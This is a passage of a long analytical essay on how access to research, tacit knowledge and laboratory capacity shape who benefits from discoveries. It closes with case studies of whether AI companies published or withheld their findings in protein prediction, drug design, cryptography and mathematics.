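If exclusive control reduces follow-on research by 25%, it would have to increase the number of discoveries by about a third to make up for the loss. Suppose 100 freely available discoveries each lead to ten later papers, or 1,000 in total. Under exclusive control, each discovery would lead to only 7.5 papers, so it would take about 133 discoveries to reach the same total. The required increase is somewhat smaller if we also count the value of the extra discoveries themselves.

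The evidence is mixed on whether losing control of a discovery discourages further invention. Wartime secrecy orders took away inventors' patent rights and their chance to sell their inventions, as well as other people's access. Gross found that firms then moved away from the affected fields, as we would expect if firms invent for profit. But *Of Mice and Academics* reports that scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice after access became easier, and German chemists invented more after losing control of their American patents.

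However, academics who create mice also get credit for their papers, so they depend less on licence fees than a company does. Governments opened the German and Bell patents after the research was done, so the owners could not cancel it. If a government announced that it would open all future discoveries, companies could spend less on research or keep their results secret. We cannot estimate how large that response would be from cases where licensing was forced after the discovery.

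### Who needed access most

Charging for access or requiring permission mainly held back outsiders. Young and small companies accounted for most of the gain from opening Bell's patents, and easier access to mice brought in new researchers. Large firms can more easily pay for a licence or employ lawyers to negotiate one. By contrast, when scientists were cut off from the other camp after 1914, the strongest lost the most, because they had been making the best use of its work and no payment could restore contact.

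Restricting access to research tools may do more harm than restricting access to finished products. The owner of a new drug usually knows what it treats and can set one price for it. The owner of a research tool, such as a gene sequence or a laboratory mouse, cannot foresee most of its uses. Celera's own scientists could not think of every test or treatment that others might develop from its gene sequences. Outsiders therefore had to bargain over ideas they had not yet tried and might not want to reveal.

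A frontier AI model has far more possible research uses than a laboratory mouse. Selling access at a posted price removes much of the bargaining that Celera's customers faced, since a chemist can pay for an answer without first negotiating a licence. But the chemist still has to enter an unpublished idea into a system run by a company that may be doing research in the same field.

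## Why can a published discovery still be hard for others to use?

Celera's customers had to sign a contract before they could see its data. In many other cases, the paper is free and nobody claims a patent, yet other laboratories still can't repeat the work. Often they lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice or contact with others and that isn't written down. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it, and nobody learns to ride from a list of instructions.

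### A laser that nobody built from the paper

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure when nobody else had got much beyond half that. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built one could build another of the simplest type in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried.

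The laboratories that succeeded in building the laser had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working one. Everyone who successfully taught the technique had built the laser themselves. Scientists twice tried and failed to learn it from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

Even the experts did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of its laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One of the laboratories that tried this found it impossible. Another laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Some scientists also held information back by answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing.

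Teaching took up a lot of the experts' time. In the year after the announcement, one of the inventors travelled 86,000 miles and his own development programme stopped. Any number of people can use a design at once, but the time an expert spends helping one group is unavailable for anything else, which makes that help "rival" in Romer's terms.

Collins chose a new experimental technique partly because it suited his argument, and he did not rule out that somebody could build the laser from publications. He later studied a much longer delay, in which Western laboratories took about 20 years, until 1999, to repeat a Russian measurement of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributes at least some of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

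Scientists could write down some of the missing know-how but don't. In *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?*, Correa, Silva and colleagues (2026) screened more than 1,300 articles on each of two standard recipes that chemists generally regard as reliable, one for gold nanoparticles and one for thin layers of molybdenum disulphide. The articles often left out critical conditions, and they found only one publication that thoroughly tested whether the molybdenum disulphide recipe gives the same result each time. Stricter reporting rules could close gaps like these, but they would not have helped the laser builders, who could not report details they didn't know themselves.

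### Copying the atomic bomb

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that this kind of know-how is crucial even to a technology whose principles are in textbooks. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team tried simply to copy it, and Stalin gave the work top priority. MacKenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original.

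Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it still took five years to copy the bomb. According to a later version of the study, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the British scientists could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they had not taken part in every aspect of the work, and they could not work out how to make the bomb just from knowing what the finished product should be like. Planners in 1944 had expected their whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

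MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer models could not replace judgement, which they had learned by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing tests. Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed in the 1980s but still lacked skilled people.

The length of these programmes is weak evidence by itself, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. The written information did give the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. Britain's successful test gave France no design information, but it weakened the belief in France that only a superpower could build a bomb. Rivals may likewise learn from a published AI discovery that a problem is solvable, and so worth their money, but learn little about how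 to solve it.

### Learning from other people's research

The laser builders with relevant experience needed fewer visits. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal named this advantage in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), defining it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. This ability depends mainly on what the firm already knows. A firm's own research therefore both produces new results and maintains the skill to use everyone else's, which is close to Kealey's point about front-line scientists.

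If using other people's research takes skill, a firm may have to do more research of its own to benefit from it. This complicates Arrow's argument that firms do too little research because others can use the results for free. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, because it can no longer tell which new developments matter. A freely published method is therefore most useful to organisations already close to the frontier.

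In the early years of biotechnology, few people had the skill to use its published discoveries. In *Intellectual Human Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* (1998), Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer studied where and when American biotechnology firms started between 1976 and 1989. The main factor was how many "star" scientists, who had published an exceptional number of gene-sequence discoveries, were active in the area. Anyone could read the discoveries in journals, but firms tended to start near the people who had made them.

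Some star scientists may have moved to places where an industry was already forming, which would make their effect look larger than it was. But a companion study of California by Zucker, Darby and Michael Armstrong found that firms benefited from stars who worked with them, not just from having stars nearby. Some of the local spillovers that economists see in patent citations may therefore be know-how that firms paid for.

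### When a model holds the know-how

AI could make expertise much easier to share, because a company can rent one model to thousands of laboratories at once without anyone having to travel. But the company can also refuse all access, and even someone who has the model's parameters cannot read them as instructions, so AI could also make expertise easier to hoard.

Renting out a model spreads only the know-how that the model has. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), general models contain much of what is in papers and textbooks but lack the craft needed to get a cell line to grow. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025.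 The participants worked on biology tasks for eight weeks without a teacher.

Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group. AI therefore gave no detectable advantage in completing them, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. AI did help people get started and progress further. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, although that difference could be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

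AI helped far more when the work was entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so absorptive capacity, the ability to make use of outside knowledge, seems to matter even when AI can supply the expertise. The laboratory trial used older models, and its result may not hold for the more capable ones released since.

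Scientists are also writing down some of their know-how in text files called "skills", which tell AI agents how to do a task. A laboratory can easily share these files or keep them private, along with old notebooks that only its own agents may search. Agents may also learn directly from equipment. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes connecting Google's Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes hypotheses, to a semi-automated reactor to work out a safer way of making a layered material. Whoever owns such a reactor also gets the record of failed attempts, which papers rarely include.

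A company can withhold a model more completely than it can withhold an expert's skill. The laser spread because scientists received visitors, answered the telephone and changed jobs. A third of the transfers that Collins mapped involved someone working at another laboratory for a time. Engineers who move to a competitor leave the model behind, but they take much of what they know about training another. If the company sells access, rivals can also train their own models on its model's answers, which is called distillation, so only a model kept for internal use comes close to being completely withheld.

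The difficulty of reading a model's parameters matters less than it may seem, because anyone with the parameters and enough compute can run the model without understanding how it works. Soviet engineers, by contrast, had to understand Fuchs's description before they could use it. If a company releases a model's parameters, others get a working copy of the skill, which no blueprint could give them.

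### More hypotheses than scientists can test

Even a laboratory with the necessary know-how may lack the time or equipment to test a new idea. In September 2026, researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study of how scientists use AI. It draws on a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's general-purpose AI Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

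Scientists used Gemini more than their share of employment would predict, and nearly half of those surveyed used some form of AI every day. Use was concentrated in countries with many scientists. General models mostly helped with analysis, coding and writing, while specialised models made predictions and generated and classified data. On average, the scientists reported saving nearly 7 hours a week, and they put most of it back into research.

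Testing has not kept pace with new hypotheses. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. For 41%, the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who saved time by using AI, almost 90% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its work, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

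How a discovery is checked depends on the field. A computer can check a formal proof, although mathematicians still have to understand it. But to check a predicted protein function, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Nearly a quarter of the scientists said their main constraint was physical experiments or data collection, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

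These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and Google sells some of the tools in question. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. If most are poor, a longer backlog does not mean that many discoveries are waiting.

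Usage records from OpenAI also suggest that AI mainly helps with desk work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. After about a third of their requests, the scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the AI's output.

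### Who owns the laboratories?

A shortage of laboratories slows leaders and followers alike. Suppose a leading company's AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses a month and a rival's proposes 100, but each company can test only ten a month. If 30% of the hypotheses the leader tests are right, compared with 20% of the rival's, the leader makes three discoveries a month and the rival makes two, despite the leader's tenfold lead in hypotheses. But if the leader builds laboratories that can test 100 hypotheses a month at the same success rate, it makes 30 discoveries a month while the rival still makes two.

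Building that capacity is slow and expensive. Meyer reports in *AI accelerating scientific discovery* that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, worked through 58 target materials in 17 days. But the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that laboratories can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. More money cannot make cells grow much faster, and a clinical trial has to wait for patients' outcomes.

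The AI start-up Periodic raised $300 million in September 2025 to build physical laboratories, and Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in automated ones. A company that owns a laboratory can test its own hypotheses first and train its next model on results that nobody else sees. If the equipment is scarce, owning it can also bring a larger share of the profits from a discovery.

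Universities, hospitals, drug companies and public research bodies have built up extensive laboratories over decades. AI companies need partners like these to test most of their hypotheses in biology and medicine, so the partners have some power to insist on publication or access to the models. Google DeepMind suggests that public bodies rent out bench space to researchers who want to test computational predictions, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of automated laboratories. Google DeepMind has also set up its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London. It funds independent scientists to test hypotheses from Co-Scientist, so they depend on one company for both the AI and the money to check its output.

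## Which of AI's discoveries outside mathematics were published, and which were kept back?

AI companies have made very different choices about what to share, sometimes within one field and a few months apart. Google DeepMind gave away its protein-prediction system AlphaFold 2 in 2021, but its sister company Isomorphic Labs keeps a more accurate system to itself. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published some findings about cryptography in full in July 2026, but by December it was withholding others.

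### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have tried to predict shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet made public. AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin in November 2020. Channing and Ghosh credit the contest with laying the groundwork, because it gave researchers one clear problem and one way of scoring answers. AlphaFold 2 was also trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures measured by laboratories around the world.

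In July 2021, DeepMind published the method behind AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein structures, and released the code and the model's weights. It also opened a free database of predicted structures with the European Bioinformatics Institute, which held more than 200 million of them within about a year. Most biologists never needed to run the system, because they could look up their protein in the database. The licence for the weights at first ruled out commercial use, but DeepMind dropped that condition in early 2022.

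David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington heard DeepMind's researchers outline their approach to AlphaFold 2 after the contest, and in under eight months built RoseTTAFold, a similar but less accurate rival. The two systems appeared in journals on the same day.

AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including the small molecules that make up most drugs. This time Google DeepMind published the paper without the code. Outsiders could use a website that allowed a few predictions a day, covered only a short list of small molecules and prohibited commercial use. After many scientists protested, the company released the code in November 2024. Academics could apply for the weights, but had to agree not to use them commercially or train competing models on the predictions.

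By then, other groups had built their own versions. A start-up released Chai-1 in September 2024, and researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in November under a licence that lets anyone use it, including drug companies. Both groups could work from the detailed description in the AlphaFold 3 paper and from mostly public data. Boltz-1 came six months after AlphaFold 3, which came three and a half years after AlphaFold 2's contest win. Even if AlphaFold 3 took only half that time to develop, the imitators needed less than 30% as long as the innovator, compared with the average of 70% that Mansfield found for ordinary products.

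Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company Alphabet founded in 2021 to design drugs, has published much less about its own system. In February 2026, it reported that its drug design engine, IsoDDE, was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how proteins and drug-like molecules fit together. The company described this as a glimpse of some of the engine's capabilities. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains that IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, which helps chemists choose which compounds to make.

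Isomorphic Labs has raised $7.7 billion since March 2025, including $5 billion in November 2026. When it announced the latest round, the company still described its engine as proprietary (Isomorphic Labs, 2026), and none of its drug candidates had reached clinical trials.

| System | Announced | What outsiders received | Similar model from another group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | Code, weights and a free database, from July 2021 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021, less accurate |
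| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | A restricted website, then code and weights for approved academics in November 2024 | Boltz-1, November 2024 |
| IsoDDE | February 2026 | Test scores and examples | Hard to establish, because outsiders cannot run IsoDDE |

Open models have also continued to improve. In June 2025, eight months before Isomorphic announced IsoDDE, researchers at MIT and the drug company Recursion released Boltz-2, which also estimates how tightly molecules bind. But the groups that copied AlphaFold 3 could work from its published method, while anyone trying to match IsoDDE has to find the improvements independently and may also lack data that Isomorphic gets from its own experiments and its partners.

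### A drug with a public formula

Insilico Medicine used AI in developing rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. One system identified a protein, TNIK, as a likely contributor to the scarring, and another helped design a molecule to block TNIK. Insilico chose the molecule in 2021 and published its structure and early test results in 2024.

In 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a trial, in 71 patients in China, of a drug that Insilico Medicine developed using generative AI. After twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial has to establish whether the drug works. The company announced in September 2026, in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*,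 that this larger trial had begun, and calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

Insilico would gain little by keeping rentosertib secret, because patent offices publish applications and regulators won't approve a drug without seeing the trial results. In return for publication, a patent lasts about 20 years from filing, and other companies can't sell rentosertib while it is in force. Chemists elsewhere can already make the drug for study, and rival companies can design different molecules that block TNIK, using Insilico's evidence that this may help patients.

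A rival would need much longer to match rentosertib's trials than to match the molecule. More than five years passed between Insilico's choice of the drug and the first Phase 3 patient, and a company with a different TNIK drug would have to run its own trials. Makers of generic copies can rely on the original trials, but in the United States they normally can't apply until five years after a new drug's approval, even if no patent protects it.

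Insilico sells access to its drug-design software, so other companies can use versions of it. Drug companies usually keep their failed molecules and detailed patient records private, although these could help others train better models or avoid approaches that don't work.

### The CRISPR-like system

CRISPR is a defence system in bacteria. Its enzymes cut DNA at chosen places, and biologists have adapted them to edit genes. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, though nobody yet knew what the new enzymes did. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. This is almost 20,000 hours of agent time, or about ten years of full-time work for one person, though an agent may achieve more or less in an hour than a biologist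 would.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude while using it. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to a September 2026 article in *The New York Times*, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

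If Anthropic is right, two groups found the same thing independently, as often happens in science. In that case, the Copenhagen team didn't need time to catch up with the AI, because it already had the result. But scientists credit whoever discloses first, so the team stood to lose much of the recognition for its work.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because Anthropic holds the records of the search and the team's conversations with Claude. An independent auditor could check who had access to those conversations and what instructions the agents received. Without such checks, some scientists will probably not share their best unpublished ideas with the most capable models. Celera's customers faced a similar problem when they had to describe their plans to a company that developed its own products.

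### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Cryptographers test a system by trying to break it, and they normally publish what they find. Anthropic followed this practice in July 2026 with *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described two flaws found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was in HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other was in a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Finding each flaw cost about $100,000 in model use.

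Neither flaw affected any system in use. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its flaw in June and gave advance copies to government and industry partners, then published both papers in full. It also released a record of the reasoning that led the model to the main idea for the AES result. Anthropic and academics at three universities built a public test of how well AI models do this kind of research. Outsiders therefore received the results and much of the method, but not the model's weights.

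In the same publication, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if an AI found a flaw with immediate consequences. It was more cautious with its next release, a set of results on lattices, the mathematics behind several new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. It showed the results to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the new result was far from threatening the current standards and that some of the other findings strengthened confidence in related systems.

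Anthropic and OpenAI had also separately found weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards.

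So very few people have access to the result, the method or the system. Without the dates, outsiders can't calculate how long the second company took to match the first. But both made their discoveries in "recent months" using unreleased models, so the lag was probably short.

#### The government's role

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government ones, called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). *The New York Times* then reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also describes a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. One fear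 among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' restrictions appear to be voluntary, unlike the secrecy orders of the Second World War. Still, the companies may have felt some pressure, since VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

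#### The argument over secrecy

The case for withholding the findings is that organisations need time to replace vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography by several years, but still do not expect to finish until the first half of 2027. Organisations can make this change without knowing what the weaknesses are, because the new standards rely on different mathematics. Secrecy therefore hinders defenders less than Celera's contracts hindered biologists, who could not design a genetic test without the sequence.

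However, secrecy prevents outside cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses are, looking for similar ones elsewhere or confirming that the new standards avoid them. Without the details, organisations that cannot replace everything at once do not know what to replace first. Johnson says the lack of detail also fed rumours that banks and large parts of the internet might become vulnerable within days or weeks.

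The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts delays in disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust cryptographic systems only because researchers have openly tried to break them for decades. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their statement, and they also have an interest in continuing their research.

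Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her second point. If American companies stopped looking, a capable foreign laboratory could still find the same flaws, and defenders would get no warning. But this does not address the risk of theft. If a foreign laboratory that is two years from finding a weakness steals an American company's notes, it can use the weakness immediately, and defenders lose two years in which they could have replaced their systems. Whether the research makes people safer depends partly on how well the companies guard it, and both say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

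### What predicts publication

Commercial value seems to explain much of the difference between the protein systems. A free database of protein shapes did not compete with anything DeepMind sold, while predictions of how drugs bind are central to Isomorphic's business. Growing competition between AI companies over the same years may also explain some of the change.

Companies do sometimes publish commercially valuable discoveries. Rentosertib is the closest of these discoveries to reaching the market, and its structure is public because a patent can protect it. A patent would protect IsoDDE less well, since a rival could copy the method and use it in its own laboratories without anyone noticing. We should therefore expect companies to disclose individual drugs but keep the systems that design them secret.

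Danger best explains which cryptography flaws Anthropic published. It published flaws in a proposed scheme and a simplified cipher, and withheld flaws in cryptography that people rely on. All these findings came from one company within months of each other, so differences in company policy cannot easily explain the contrast. Danger also led companies to withhold findings, while commercial interests mostly led them to withhold AI systems.

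Prestige encourages companies to publish. AlphaFold won Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind a share of the 2024 chemistry Nobel. In United Nations University's *AI could usher in a golden age of research*, the economist Emanuele Pugliese argues that any team that solved the problem of predicting protein structures would have earned the prize, whatever its methods. If so, a company can win recognition in biology, as in mathematics, without giving away its AI system. Prestige may also help explain why Anthropic announced its enzyme system before anyone knew what it was for. If the enzymes prove useful for editing genes, later findings about them may appear first in patent applications.

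Results that are easy to check are easier to publish. The HAWK result came with code that others could run. Claude found the AES result in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on Matthew Green's cryptography blog, explains that formal proofs can help with results like this, but that experts often still have to check whether the computer has proved the right statement. In July, Anthropic had several other cryptographic results that it planned to publish after more checking. Some discoveries may therefore stay private for months because nobody has had time to check them.

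All these cases are public because somebody chose to talk about them. Isomorphic wanted to show investors and partners what its engine could do, and Anthropic and OpenAI wanted organisations to replace vulnerable systems. A company whose AI finds a cheaper way to train models has no similar reason to mention it, so the known cases probably make AI companies look more open than they are.

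## What did the AI mathematics of 2026 show?

Mathematics offers the clearest test so far of what outsiders gain when a company publishes its results but not the system that found them. Anyone can read a proof, and checking it doesn't require a laboratory. Many of the AI proofs of 2026 were written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so readers did not have to trust the companies.

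### What mathematicians built on the first results

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős guessed that the maximum number of such pairs grows barely faster than the number of points. The model used algebraic number theory to find arrangements with many more pairs.

Smithsonian Magazine reports that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon found an even better arrangement using the same approach. Sawin, Thomas Bloom and their colleagues then used similar techniques to settle another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom said that knowing a solution might be possible made him willing to try harder, much as Britain's atomic test had encouraged France. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five later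 papers that built on the May result. The follow-up work came quickly, though the problem was famous and many people were watching.

In May, OpenAI published a proof that mathematicians had rewritten and a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning. The rewritten proof was easier to read, which probably helped follow-on research. But OpenAI did not release the model's original output, so outsiders could not study how the model had found the proof.

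The lag in capability also looked short. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, the mathematician Xiao Ma got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could use, to reproduce the result. But finding a solution is easier when you know one exists, so this does not prove the public model could have found it first.

In August, OpenAI published ten more results, from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. It estimated that the model's output in finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for another of its models. One result extended a theorem about quantum games that Henry Yuen had proved in 2016. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he had tried the public GPT 5.5 on the problem a month earlier without much progress. By early September, OpenAI was selling access to Astra, so outsiders waited only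 a few weeks for a model like the one that had solved the problem.

### Eighty-eight hours on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call "blowing up". The official statement has four versions. In versions A and B, the motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid, and in versions C and D, it can blow up under a smooth outside force.

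Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year. They collaborated personally, without their employers' involvement. They built on Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's method of using an outside force to make a fluid blow up, and worked with both Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. On 15 August they reached a proof that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can blow up under a smooth force. Lean confirmed the proof, but Scientific American reports that the AI models' English explanation was barely readable. The two men began working through the proof step by step to write a version others could follow.

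On 1 September, OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company then set groups of AI agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents ran on a new internal model that OpenAI had been training since 28 August. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group.

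Nearly 100 of the agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations can blow up even with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof to build on. It also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, found a proof of versions C and D on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. A second model took another 17 hours to check it in Lean.

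The Navier–Stokes work produced about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes) for all the problems. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would have cost $15 million at OpenAI's public prices for Astra (Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would have cost about $6.5 million. A university mathematician could have paid for the ten August results out of a small grant, but not for the Navier–Stokes work, even with full access to the model.

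### Who solved what, and with whose data

OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge on 6 September, believing that they too had solved Navier–Stokes, and learned that they had solved the Euler problem with an outside force. By Willison's account, OpenAI offered to wait until Buckmaster had published, or to let him write the paper on OpenAI's result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. Buckmaster declined. He and Alpöge published on 7 September, before they had finished making their proof readable, and OpenAI announced its own proof the next day. OpenAI acknowledged that the pair had been first to solve the Euler problem with a force, and said that it would not claim the Millennium Prize.

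Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI focused on outside forces after hearing about the pair's progress. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a similar method to the pair's, although its Euler proof is quite different. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that the pair's work had influenced the company's. The similarity in method is weak evidence of copying, because the agents could have read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. Versions C and D are also in the official problem statement, so a company that tried every version would have tried them without a tip.

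The question about data is harder. Buckmaster had put all the project's drafts into Codex, and asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on them. OpenAI replied that nobody, human or AI, had seen the pair's work before the pair published it, and that it had not accessed any specific user's data to solve the problem. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this "unlikely". According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), Buckmaster said he was making no accusation.

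As with Anthropic's CRISPR-like enzymes, only the company has the records. Even an auditor who found the pair's sessions in the training data would struggle to tell whether they made any difference, because training blends the influence of an enormous number of documents.

### Why a rumour gives researchers a reason to hide problems

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that AI can now solve so many problems that promising problems have themselves become scarce and valuable. Even a rumour that someone is working on one, he said, can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Researchers may therefore stop telling each other about promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science. Willison likewise asked whether knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now trigger millions of dollars of spending.

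Researchers have always had some reason to hide unfinished work, because a rival might publish first. A mathematician with a year's head start used to be fairly safe, since a rival who heard about the idea still needed many months to catch up. If the rival needs four days, a head start protects only someone who is within four days of publishing. Talking about the work early still brings advice and collaborators, but the risk is far greater.

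Secrecy cannot protect every problem, though. The Millennium problems are on a public list, and OpenAI went on to try thousands of other open problems without needing a rumour about each. A mathematician gains little by hiding an interest in a famous question that AI companies will attempt anyway. Mathematicians have more reason to hide a question that nobody else has asked, or an approach that nobody else has thought of. Tao's argument is therefore strongest for the ideas that colleagues would gain most from hearing about.

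It is too early to measure how many researchers have become more secretive. The Navier–Stokes case is only one episode, and OpenAI's effort also depended on a new, much more capable model. Companies will spend less in response to rumours if they come to see work on famous problems as poor publicity.

### The medallists object

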